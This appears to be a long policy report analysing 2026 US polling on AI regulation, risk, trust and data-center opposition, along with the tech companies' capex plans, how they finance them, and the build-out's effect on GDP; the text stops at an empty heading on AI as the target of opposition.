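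For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June 2026 and asked them to choose between two policies at a time. One option was standards that would require companies to guard against extreme risks, such as help with bioweapons. Another was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

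| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards 66%, ban 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap. The ban closely resembles the pause that nearly two-thirds supported in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Much of the support for a pause therefore probably reflects opposition to unregulated development, and would shift to binding rules if voters believed they could get them. In a September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is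 consistent with this interpretation.

People are less certain about which level of government should act. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent were not sure. Fewer people support federal preemption of state laws. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 16 percent said states should be barred from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress passes a law.

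### Catastrophic risk

In the CBS News poll, a majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, two-thirds thought that advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if built without proper safeguards. The institute counted a chance of 61 percent or more as "likely".

A person might think disaster likely without safeguards and unlikely with them, so the two-thirds are not predicting disaster. But many respondents would find a lack of safeguards plausible, since half of Americans in the same survey believed that companies would build what the institute calls Expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

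Support for keeping AI under human control is even higher. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that this should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address.

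The AI Policy Institute's percentages probably overstate how strongly people feel. Both questions were open to agreement bias, and the one about Congress combined a belief about the risk with a demand for action. The off-switch question mentioned no drawbacks, which left respondents little reason to oppose the idea, so the 86 percent does not measure how many voters would accept slower progress or higher prices to get an off switch.

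### Whom people trust

Most Americans trust neither the government nor companies to manage AI well. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup asked about businesses in general, and 27 percent trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

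Neither party benefits much from this distrust. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Two-thirds disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and about two-thirds doubt that the government can regulate it effectively. These views are compatible, because someone who thinks the government has done almost nothing has reason both to demand rules and to doubt that good ones are coming. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the president's policy amounted to letting companies do whatever they want.

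### Who differs from whom

In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew analysis, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In Pew's surveys from 2021 until then, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats.

Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to say that AI is under-regulated and developing too quickly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

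Part of the gap on regulation probably reflects who is president. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. A Democrat who says that "the government" has done too little may be criticizing the administration as well as the policy. The gap was much smaller when the AI Policy Institute asked about specific safeguards without naming the administration, with 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferring mandatory standards to no regulation. But feelings about the president are not the whole explanation, because the parties were 22 points apart on the question about pace, which did not mention the government either.

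Adults under 30 have changed their views on AI more than any other age group. Gallup found that 47 percent of them thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. The share who had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent in a year. In Pew's June survey, 73 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier.

Whether young people are now the most negative group depends on the question. They were in Annenberg's summer survey, where 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. But when Pew asked about feelings, the oldest group was still slightly more concerned than young adults, and only 4 percent of the oldest group were more excited than concerned. An older person may feel uneasy about AI without expecting it to do more harm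 than good. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose much more steeply with age, from 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73 percent of those 65 and over. Its opt-in sample covered only likely voters, so it is weaker evidence about young adults as a whole than Pew's or Annenberg's.

Women are more negative about AI than men, although they are now about as likely to use chatbots (47 percent of women and 50 percent of men). In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 43 percent of women and 36 percent of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 68 percent of women and 58 percent of men said it was advancing too quickly. The difference was larger for personal benefits, which 17 percent of women and 29 percent of men expected.

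College graduates are more supportive of AI than other Americans in some ways and more skeptical in others. Half of those with a bachelor's degree told Pew it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 39 percent of those without one. But 62 percent of graduates expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, compared with 46 percent of non-graduates.

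### Why heavy users are less negative

People who use AI a lot expect less harm from it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of those who had used it many times or almost every day. The difference remained after Annenberg accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion.

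This does not show that using AI causes people to approve of it. Opinions may instead affect use, since people who expect harm from AI have a reason to avoid it. An illustrator who thinks AI companies copied her work, for example, may refuse to use a chatbot. Something Annenberg did not account for could also affect both use and approval. A programmer whose employer provides AI tools may use them every day and expect to earn more because of them, while a truck driver may have no use for them and expect to lose his job.

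The size of the difference is uncertain too. In Annenberg's spring survey, 46 percent of nonusers and 34 percent of heavy users expected a negative impact, a gap of 12 points instead of 25. The surveys included only 195 nonusers in the spring and 253 in the summer, so the percentages for nonusers have wide margins of error.

In the Annenberg surveys, heavy users of AI differed most from nonusers in their views of its benefits. Among heavy users, 72 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 44 percent expected one on education, compared with 31 percent and 14 percent of nonusers. The two groups were almost equally negative about AI's effects on jobs and privacy. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same share as among all Americans, half of whom were worried.

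Chatbot use rose by about half between 2024 and 2026, while Pew's measure of concern went from 51 to 52 percent. This suggests that using AI does not make people much more favorable toward it, although other events, such as news of layoffs, could have canceled out a favorable effect. A better test would follow individuals and see whether those who start using AI become less negative. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its surveys, which is enough for a first attempt, but the surveys were four months apart, a short time for opinions to change.

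### Insiders and experts

People who build AI expect it to advance much faster than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91 percent of the responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

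The method makes the figure for the public less exact than it looks. According to Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a summary for a Korean developers' forum, the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel. The researchers excluded "don't know" answers, which were 12 to 21 percent of the total, depending on the question. Including them would have lowered the 39 percent figure to between 31 and 34 percent. When the pollster repeated the question in September, the figure rose to 44 percent. These differences are all much smaller than the 52-point gap.

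The 1,334 employees use advanced AI every day, which gives them evidence most people lack. But they are not neutral judges, because they chose to work at an AI company and may gain financially if it succeeds. The survey measured what they thought AI would be able to do, not whether they thought it would be good for the country.

In a Pew comparison published in April 2025, and now dated, 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of US adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). Only 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports similar gaps for medical care, where 84 percent of experts and 44 percent of the public expected a positive impact, and for the economy, where 69 percent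 of experts and 21 percent of the public did.

Experts already shared some of the public's worries. Thirty-nine percent of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 19 percent expected an increase. Both groups thought AI would hurt elections and personal relationships. By September 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report, even leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

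### Is opposition a result of ignorance?

Supporters of AI sometimes say that people oppose it because they don't understand it. If that were the main reason, people who know more about AI should be less negative, and public opinion should improve as people learn more about it.

Experts and heavy users are less negative, which supports the claim. But experts also differ from the public in their incomes and careers, and heavy users may have viewed AI more favorably before they started using it. Knowing about AI seems to make little difference by itself. When Annenberg considered how much people had heard about AI together with how much they used it, only use predicted a less negative outlook. Young adults had heard more about AI than people over 65 and were more negative about its effect on the country.

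Changes over time are stronger evidence against the claim. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, yet views of AI worsened in the last year of that period. People may overrate their own knowledge, so the increase doesn't prove that they understand AI better. But they were also less likely in 2026 than in 2023 to say that AI was worse than people at driving or at giving financial and medical advice. The share who said AI did more harm than good stayed about the same between those years.

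The public's wariness of AI seems more consistent with a belief that AI will be powerful but may benefit other people than with a belief that it is useless. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the growth implied by each person's answers. The median US adult's answers implied growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, far above the country's usual rate but well below the 17.1 percent implied by the median Anthropic employee's answers.

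Teaching people what insiders expect might increase opposition. Among both US workers and Anthropic's staff, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the correlation was about equally strong in both groups. Changing someone's forecast of AI progress wouldn't necessarily change their forecast of unemployment, but convincing a truck driver that AI will improve as fast as Anthropic's employees expect would probably make him more worried about his job.

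## What the companies plan to spend, and who decides it

The four largest spenders raised their combined spending plans for 2026 from more than $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. The table shows the forecasts Fitzgerald recorded and each company's third-quarter spending, in billions of dollars.

| Company | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast | Spent in third quarter |
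|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210 |

Amazon plans to spend the most, at $220 billion. It spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), so the plan would be a 72 percent increase.

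Only Microsoft lowered its forecast in October. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that the company had expected to spend more than $50 billion in the third quarter. It spent about $5 billion less. According to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that other companies had delivered computing capacity late.

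The full-year totals depend on very high spending in the fourth quarter. Meta must spend at least $49 billion that quarter, 41 percent more than in the third, to reach the bottom of its range, and Alphabet must spend at least $63 billion. If equipment arrives a few weeks late, some of this spending will move into 2027 without anyone canceling a project.

The companies have described their 2027 spending plans only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. The four would reach that if their quarterly spending in 2027 averaged about 19 percent more than in the third quarter of 2026.

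### What the totals include and omit

The companies do not all count capex the same way. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes assets it acquired without paying cash during the quarter, such as those under finance leases (long leases that accountants treat as purchases). Its cash spending was $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon also includes finance leases, while 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), an account of Amazon's call with investors, gives a lower figure of $75.9 billion. Using the lower figures for both companies would reduce the third-quarter total by only about 4 percent.

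Some of the money will be spent abroad or on things that have little to do with AI. The forecasts include data centers in other countries, and Amazon's $220 billion also covers warehouse robots and satellites. About two-thirds of Amazon's third-quarter capex, $51.1 billion, went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs ordinary websites and databases as well as AI models.

The totals also leave out much of what the companies have promised to pay later. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion in purchase commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is more than all four companies combined plan to spend in 2026, but it covers many years and includes electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet begun. It has guaranteed another $98.5 billion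 of other companies' obligations for data centers and power equipment, which it must pay only if those companies fail to. Adding these sums to annual capex would count many purchases twice, because they will be recorded as capex when the equipment arrives.

Meta will use large data centers in Louisiana and Texas without paying most of the construction cost. It owns 20 percent of the projects, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, so its share of the investment is about $8 billion. It will pay rent once the buildings open in 2028 and 2029.

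The four-company total excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and Oracle. Oracle does its own building, so the total omits projects such as the one it shares with OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent computing capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Headline figures for AI developers' commitments therefore overlap with the cloud companies' capex. If OpenAI agrees to pay Microsoft $10 billion in rent, and Microsoft uses the contract to justify buying $8 billion of chips, adding the two sums to get $18 billion of investment would be double counting.

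### How the companies pay

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter but spent more cash than its business generated. This is possible because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. A $600,000 server that lasts six years reduces profit by $100,000 a year, but the company pays the full $600,000 at the start.

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus what it spends on property and equipment. Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion in the quarter and its capex was $51.4 billion, so its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. To cover the gap and raise additional cash, it sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Capex was the largest cause of the shortfall, but Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion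 European fine and built up its inventory.

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year, even though cash from its operations rose 29 percent, according to Amazon (2026). The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $62.4 billion, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Microsoft was the only one with positive free cash flow in the third quarter, and it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release.

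Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), which summarizes research by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, warns that the industry increasingly relies on debt structures that mask the real risk.

Less free cash flow makes the plans more vulnerable to delay. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center and expects it to bring in $11 billion after running costs, measured in today's money. If its investors require a return of 10 percent a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of that income to $10 billion (11 ÷ 1.10) and eliminates the gain. A company with spare cash can wait, but one that has borrowed must pay interest in the meantime, and if nervous lenders demand a higher return, each month of waiting costs more.

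A delay also costs a company more once its chips have arrived. If a county refuses a permit before the company has ordered them, the company keeps most of its money and can look for another site, but chips already in storage lose value as newer models overtake them. This is a large risk because most capex goes to equipment that ages quickly. Alphabet spends about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of six years. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's capex goes to short-lived assets, mainly processors.

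### Whose signals enter the decision

Executives and boards decide how much to invest, and shareholders have limited power to stop them. At Meta they have almost none, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) describes a securities filing in which Meta warned that his voting power could fall to about 53 percent or lower if he had to sell shares to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires. At 53 percent, he could still outvote all the other shareholders. Meta plans to issue new non-voting shares, which would let it raise money and let him sell stock without weakening his control.

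The strongest argument for building more is customer demand. Microsoft has yet to deliver $677 billion of services that business customers have contracted for, AWS $578 billion and Alphabet $567.7 billion, a total of $1.8 trillion. Hood said that demand still exceeded supply, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers took up new capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it.

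These contracts are weaker evidence of demand than their size suggests. They include products other than AI, and some of the customers depend on the cloud companies for money. Alphabet's total includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If an AI developer failed, its investor could lose both the stake and the cloud revenue it expected from that developer.

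Competition also pushes spending up. Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and says Amazon must invest to stay in the lead, though he conceded that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient. A company that slowed down alone could lose customers to the other three, so each has a reason to build faster than it would without competitors. Public dislike of the whole industry does not change this incentive, because it gives none of the four an advantage over the others.

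Investors can respond by selling. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after its October results, their worst trading day ever, and the company lost $500 billion in value. Investors were also worried about slower growth in Google's search business, so the fall was not only a reaction to capex. Microsoft's shares rose in after-hours trading despite its spending, because its cloud business had grown faster. Alphabet gave its 2027 forecast before the fall, so its next forecast will be a better test of whether investors can change its plans.

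Companies cannot quickly overcome limits on the supply of equipment by spending more, as Microsoft's late deliveries show. Carollo and colleagues also found rising prices for goods that data centers need, such as memory chips. Part of the growth in capex may therefore reflect higher prices rather than more computing power.

Public opinion has no comparable place in the decision. If opposition to data centers rose from 50 to 70 percent, the $10 billion example would change only if a public body raised the project's cost, delayed it or banned the product it was meant to run. Executives may respond earlier if they expect such action. They may also dislike being unpopular or worry that employees will leave, but these pressures are small compared with $1.8 trillion in contracts.

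### Does using AI count as supporting it?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. One argument for the build-out is that such figures are a form of public support, because people's choice to use AI can reveal more than what they tell a pollster. On this view, someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a cover letter and then tells Pew that AI is worrying has still supported the industry in the way that matters. Such use also helps explain why the companies need more computers.

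The argument has some force. Use shows that people get something from the product that they would miss, and a politician who proposed banning chatbots would have to answer to the roughly half of American adults who use them.

People decide whether to use a product based on what it does for them, so their use is weak evidence of its effects on everyone else. A commuter who drives on a highway has not agreed to the demolition of the neighborhood it runs through. A student can likewise find a chatbot useful and object to a data center's effect on the town's water supply. By refusing to use the chatbot, the student would lose a useful tool without protecting the water, because one person's use makes almost no difference to how much a company builds.

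Some people use AI without much choice, because an employer requires it or a company has added it to a search engine or word processor they already use. OpenAI's figure also covers the whole world, while American officials answer to American voters. And researchers can ask users for their opinions instead of inferring them from behavior. A Rutgers survey found that about half of daily users were worried about AI.

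User numbers are therefore good evidence that Americans don't reject AI products, but they don't reliably measure acceptance of the scale or location of the investment. Use also affects the investment by bringing in revenue, which adds to the case for a new data center whether the user is worried or enthusiastic about AI.

### What the build-out adds to the economy

The United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), on data centers and the computers and communications equipment in them, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). The four companies' plans for 2026 equal about 2.2 percent of the same GDP, although part of that money goes abroad. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) notes that this would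 be larger relative to the economy than the railroad, highway or telecommunications booms.

The effect on GDP is much smaller than the spending. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare what happened with what would have happened without the boom. He counted only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He estimates that by then the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point.

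Imports explain most of the difference. When Microsoft buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, the purchase adds $1 million to investment and $1 million to imports, which are subtracted from GDP, so it adds nothing directly to US GDP. Furman assumes that companies import 75 percent of what they buy, including close to 90 percent of computers but about 10 percent of construction. About 1 of the 1.3 percentage points therefore went to foreign producers.

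The stock market boom matters about as much as the construction because people who feel richer spend more. With this effect included, Furman's estimate rises to 0.6 percent of GDP, and unemployment is about 0.3 points lower. If the build-out ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, the model predicts growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year and a quarter point the year after, far short of a recession.

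Furman stresses that this is only one model. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks have begun but calls "debatable and not large". Those gains are the main economic reason for building data centers, so his estimate measures the effect of the spending, not the eventual value of what it buys.

Other estimates look larger because they measure something else. Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He cautioned that the economy would still have grown without it, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Three Federal Reserve economists found that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Imports mute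 AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Their figure accounts for imports but covers a broader range of spending, including software and power infrastructure. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that imports reduced AI's contribution to growth in 2025.

### Who gains and who pays

Shareholders have gained the most so far. Seven companies at the center of the build-out account for about two-fifths of the increase in US public companies' value since ChatGPT launched. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about 50%. An American with a retirement account probably owns some of these shares, but most of the gain goes to people who already had large holdings.

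Chip and equipment makers, many of them abroad, also gain, as do the construction firms and electricians who build the data centers. Some local governments collect substantial property tax on the centers, though exemptions return part of the revenue to the companies.

Borrowers bear some of the cost. The boom added demand to an economy already near full employment, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target. In Furman's model, the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates, which makes mortgages more expensive and discourages home building. A year earlier, the economist Neil Dutta had warned of such crowding out, Ma (2025) reported in *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*.

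Construction data fit that warning. Over the past year, cost-adjusted spending on nonresidential building other than data centers and power fell 13 percent, and spending on factories fell 22 percent. Private investment outside data centers and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Tariffs, weak demand for offices or the end of an earlier factory boom could also have caused these declines, so they do not prove that data centers displaced other projects.

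Consumers help pay for the investment through higher prices. Carollo and colleagues found that rising costs for memory chips and other inputs, together with higher software prices, had raised overall inflation. Laptop buyers compete for memory chips with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars. People who live near a data center may also face noise, pressure on the water supply and higher electricity bills. The companies have little financial reason to consider these effects unless a public body makes them pay, for example by charging data centers a higher rate for power.

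## Why opposition centers on data centers

During 2026, Americans became more opposed to data centers in their area, but not more negative about AI in general. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

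Other pollsters who repeated their questions also found large increases in opposition. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition in Heatmap's polls rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in February 2026 and 75 percent in August 2026. The table also includes Politico's series and the Pew results that Kennedy reports.

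| Poll | View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Oppose data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Politico | Oppose data centers within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
| Heatmap, in NationofChange | Oppose a data center near their home | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Pew, in Kennedy | Mostly bad for the environment | 39% (January 2026) | 54% (July–August 2026) |
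| Pew | Mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Pew | Mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Pew | Mostly bad for local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Pew | Mostly bad for local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

The polls show different levels because their wording and sampling differ, but they all moved in the same direction. Some of Pew's increase may come from people forming a first opinion rather than changing their minds. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) separately counted people who had not heard of data centers, so they were not among those who called data centers bad for anything.

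Opinion on AI did change on one issue, its environmental impact. Labow (2026) reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* that 53 percent of adults were extremely or very concerned about this impact in July 2026, up from 41 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38 to 60 percent. AP-NORC conducted the poll with the University of Chicago's energy institute. The question was about AI, but most of AI's environmental impact comes from data centers and the power plants that supply them.

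### Who is opposed

People who use AI often are about as likely to oppose a local data center as people who never use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 60 percent of heavy users and 64 percent of nonusers were opposed, a difference well within the margin of error. The two groups were 25 points apart on whether AI would harm the country. People's AI use in the spring also did not predict whether they would oppose a data center in the summer.

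Opposition is higher among Democrats, but at least half of Republicans share it in most polls. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the UMass Poll's researchers for Talking Points Memo, puts opposition at 76 percent among Democrats, 67 percent among independents and 52 percent among Republicans. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, report that opposition grew much faster among Democrats than among Republicans in the first half of the year.

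Feelings about the president probably explain part of this gap. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) cites a February Politico poll in which people's views of data centers swung when the pollster associated the projects with Donald Trump. He has promoted data centers all year, which gives Democrats another reason to dislike them. It also gives Republicans a reason to like them, but about half of Republicans are still opposed.

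Opposition now varies more by age. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports no meaningful differences in March by age, race, education or income, or between city and country. By the summer, Annenberg found 70 percent of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57 percent of those 65 and over.

### The reasons people give

Pollsters can ask people to give reasons in their own words or offer them a list. Answers in people's own words show what comes to mind first. A list reminds people of concerns they might not have mentioned, and pollsters can use it to rank concerns only if respondents have to choose between them.

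When people explain their opposition to data centers in their own words, they most often cite the environment. In April, half of the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including utility bills. Only 14 percent gave AI itself as a reason, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026). In the UMass Poll, 28 percent of respondents wrote about environmental harm and 15 percent about quality of life. In the National Security Institute's June survey, "water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties.

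Electricity bills are more prominent when surveys give respondents a fixed list of answers. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports that 59 percent of respondents would think about higher energy or water prices, 50 percent about environmental harm, 27 percent about new jobs and 27 percent about tax revenue. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities were extremely or very concerned about electricity prices and the water supply in communities with data centers.

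ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from a campaign group, found that between 73 and 77 percent of registered voters were concerned about each of six possible effects, from industrial noise to taxpayer subsidies. Such similar figures suggest that many respondents said yes to everything on the list, so the poll is poor evidence about which concern matters most. It did ask about deals made without public input, which few other polls covered, and 77 percent were concerned about them. Distrust of the companies is part of this concern. In Ramakrishnan and Sanders's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (2026), Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, said that companies were making decisions for themselves and not for the communities where they build. Sharmin Hossain, who protested in Philadelphia in August, told WHYY that "unaccountable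 tech companies" were using the buildings to expand surveillance (*Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026).

In a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere examined how the effects people expect from a data center relate to their support for one. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes the results. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. The relationship shrank by about half once he accounted for expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expectations about quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor.

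The "quality of life" result is less informative than it looks because the phrase is close to an overall verdict. A person who opposes a data center because of its water use will probably also say that it would make life in the town worse. The survey shows that bills are not the only reason for opposition, but it does not show what the other reasons are.

### Three explanations

People may oppose a data center because they dislike any large industrial building near their home. They may object to higher bills or harm to their surroundings from a project whose profits go elsewhere. Or they may dislike AI and see the data center as the one part of it they can stop.

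A survey experiment could separate these motives by describing a proposed building to randomly chosen groups and varying three details: whether it is a data center or a warehouse, whether its computers train AI or store photographs, and whether the company or all customers pay for the grid upgrades. If people mainly disliked large buildings, these details would make little difference. If they mainly objected to the costs, opposition would fall when the company paid. If they mainly objected to AI, opposition would fall when the computers stored photographs. Existing polls cover parts of this test.

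#### Any large building

In late 2025, dislike of large buildings was a good explanation for opposition to data centers. Ansolabehere scored support for four kinds of local project from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, below e-commerce warehouses (0.61) and car factories (0.57) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). Respondents seemed to judge data centers much as they judged other industrial projects.

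Polls show that Americans object more to a local data center than to a local warehouse or power plant. In August 2026, ITIF and Public First found that support exceeded opposition by 21 points for a warehouse and by 2 points for a power plant, while opposition to a data center exceeded support by 20 points. If nearby land had no other viable use, 49 percent would rather leave it empty and 33 percent would accept a data center. Gallup found that 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant and 71 percent opposed a data center. Size cannot account for these gaps, because a data center often stands out less than a power plant and brings less traffic than a warehouse.

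People who object only to a data center's location should still think data centers are good for the country, but few Americans do. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that 51 percent called new data centers bad for the country and 20 percent called them good. Even if everyone in that 20 percent opposed a data center in their own community, they would make up less than a third of local opponents. The true share must be smaller, because some of them would welcome one.

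Location still affects some people's views. Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the climate campaign America Is All In, found that 43 percent of respondents favored data centers nationally and 34 percent opposed them. In their own communities, 35 percent favored them and 44 percent were opposed. But only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

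#### Paying for others' gain

Complaints about subsidies, bills and private deals all suggest a sense of unfairness. Most members of both parties told AP-NORC that data centers should have to pay for grid upgrades. In earlier interviews and site visits reviewed by Koyama and colleagues, residents often accepted data centers as necessary but asked whether the local benefits justified the burdens.

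Higher energy bills are unlikely to be the main grievance. In Gallup's March survey, 73 percent of people worried about the availability and cost of energy opposed a local data center, but so did 65 percent of those who were not worried. The gap was much larger for environmental quality, with 78 percent of those worried about it opposed, compared with 52 percent of those who were not. In the National Security Institute's survey, the median non-supporter wanted a $10,000 rebate, far more than higher bills would probably cost them, though the offer was hypothetical.

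The unfairness explanation is harder to dismiss if it includes water, noise and having no say. This broader version fits nearly every reason people give for their opposition, so it is also hard to test. The best evidence would come from residents' votes in towns where a company had offered to cover all the costs.

#### AI as the target

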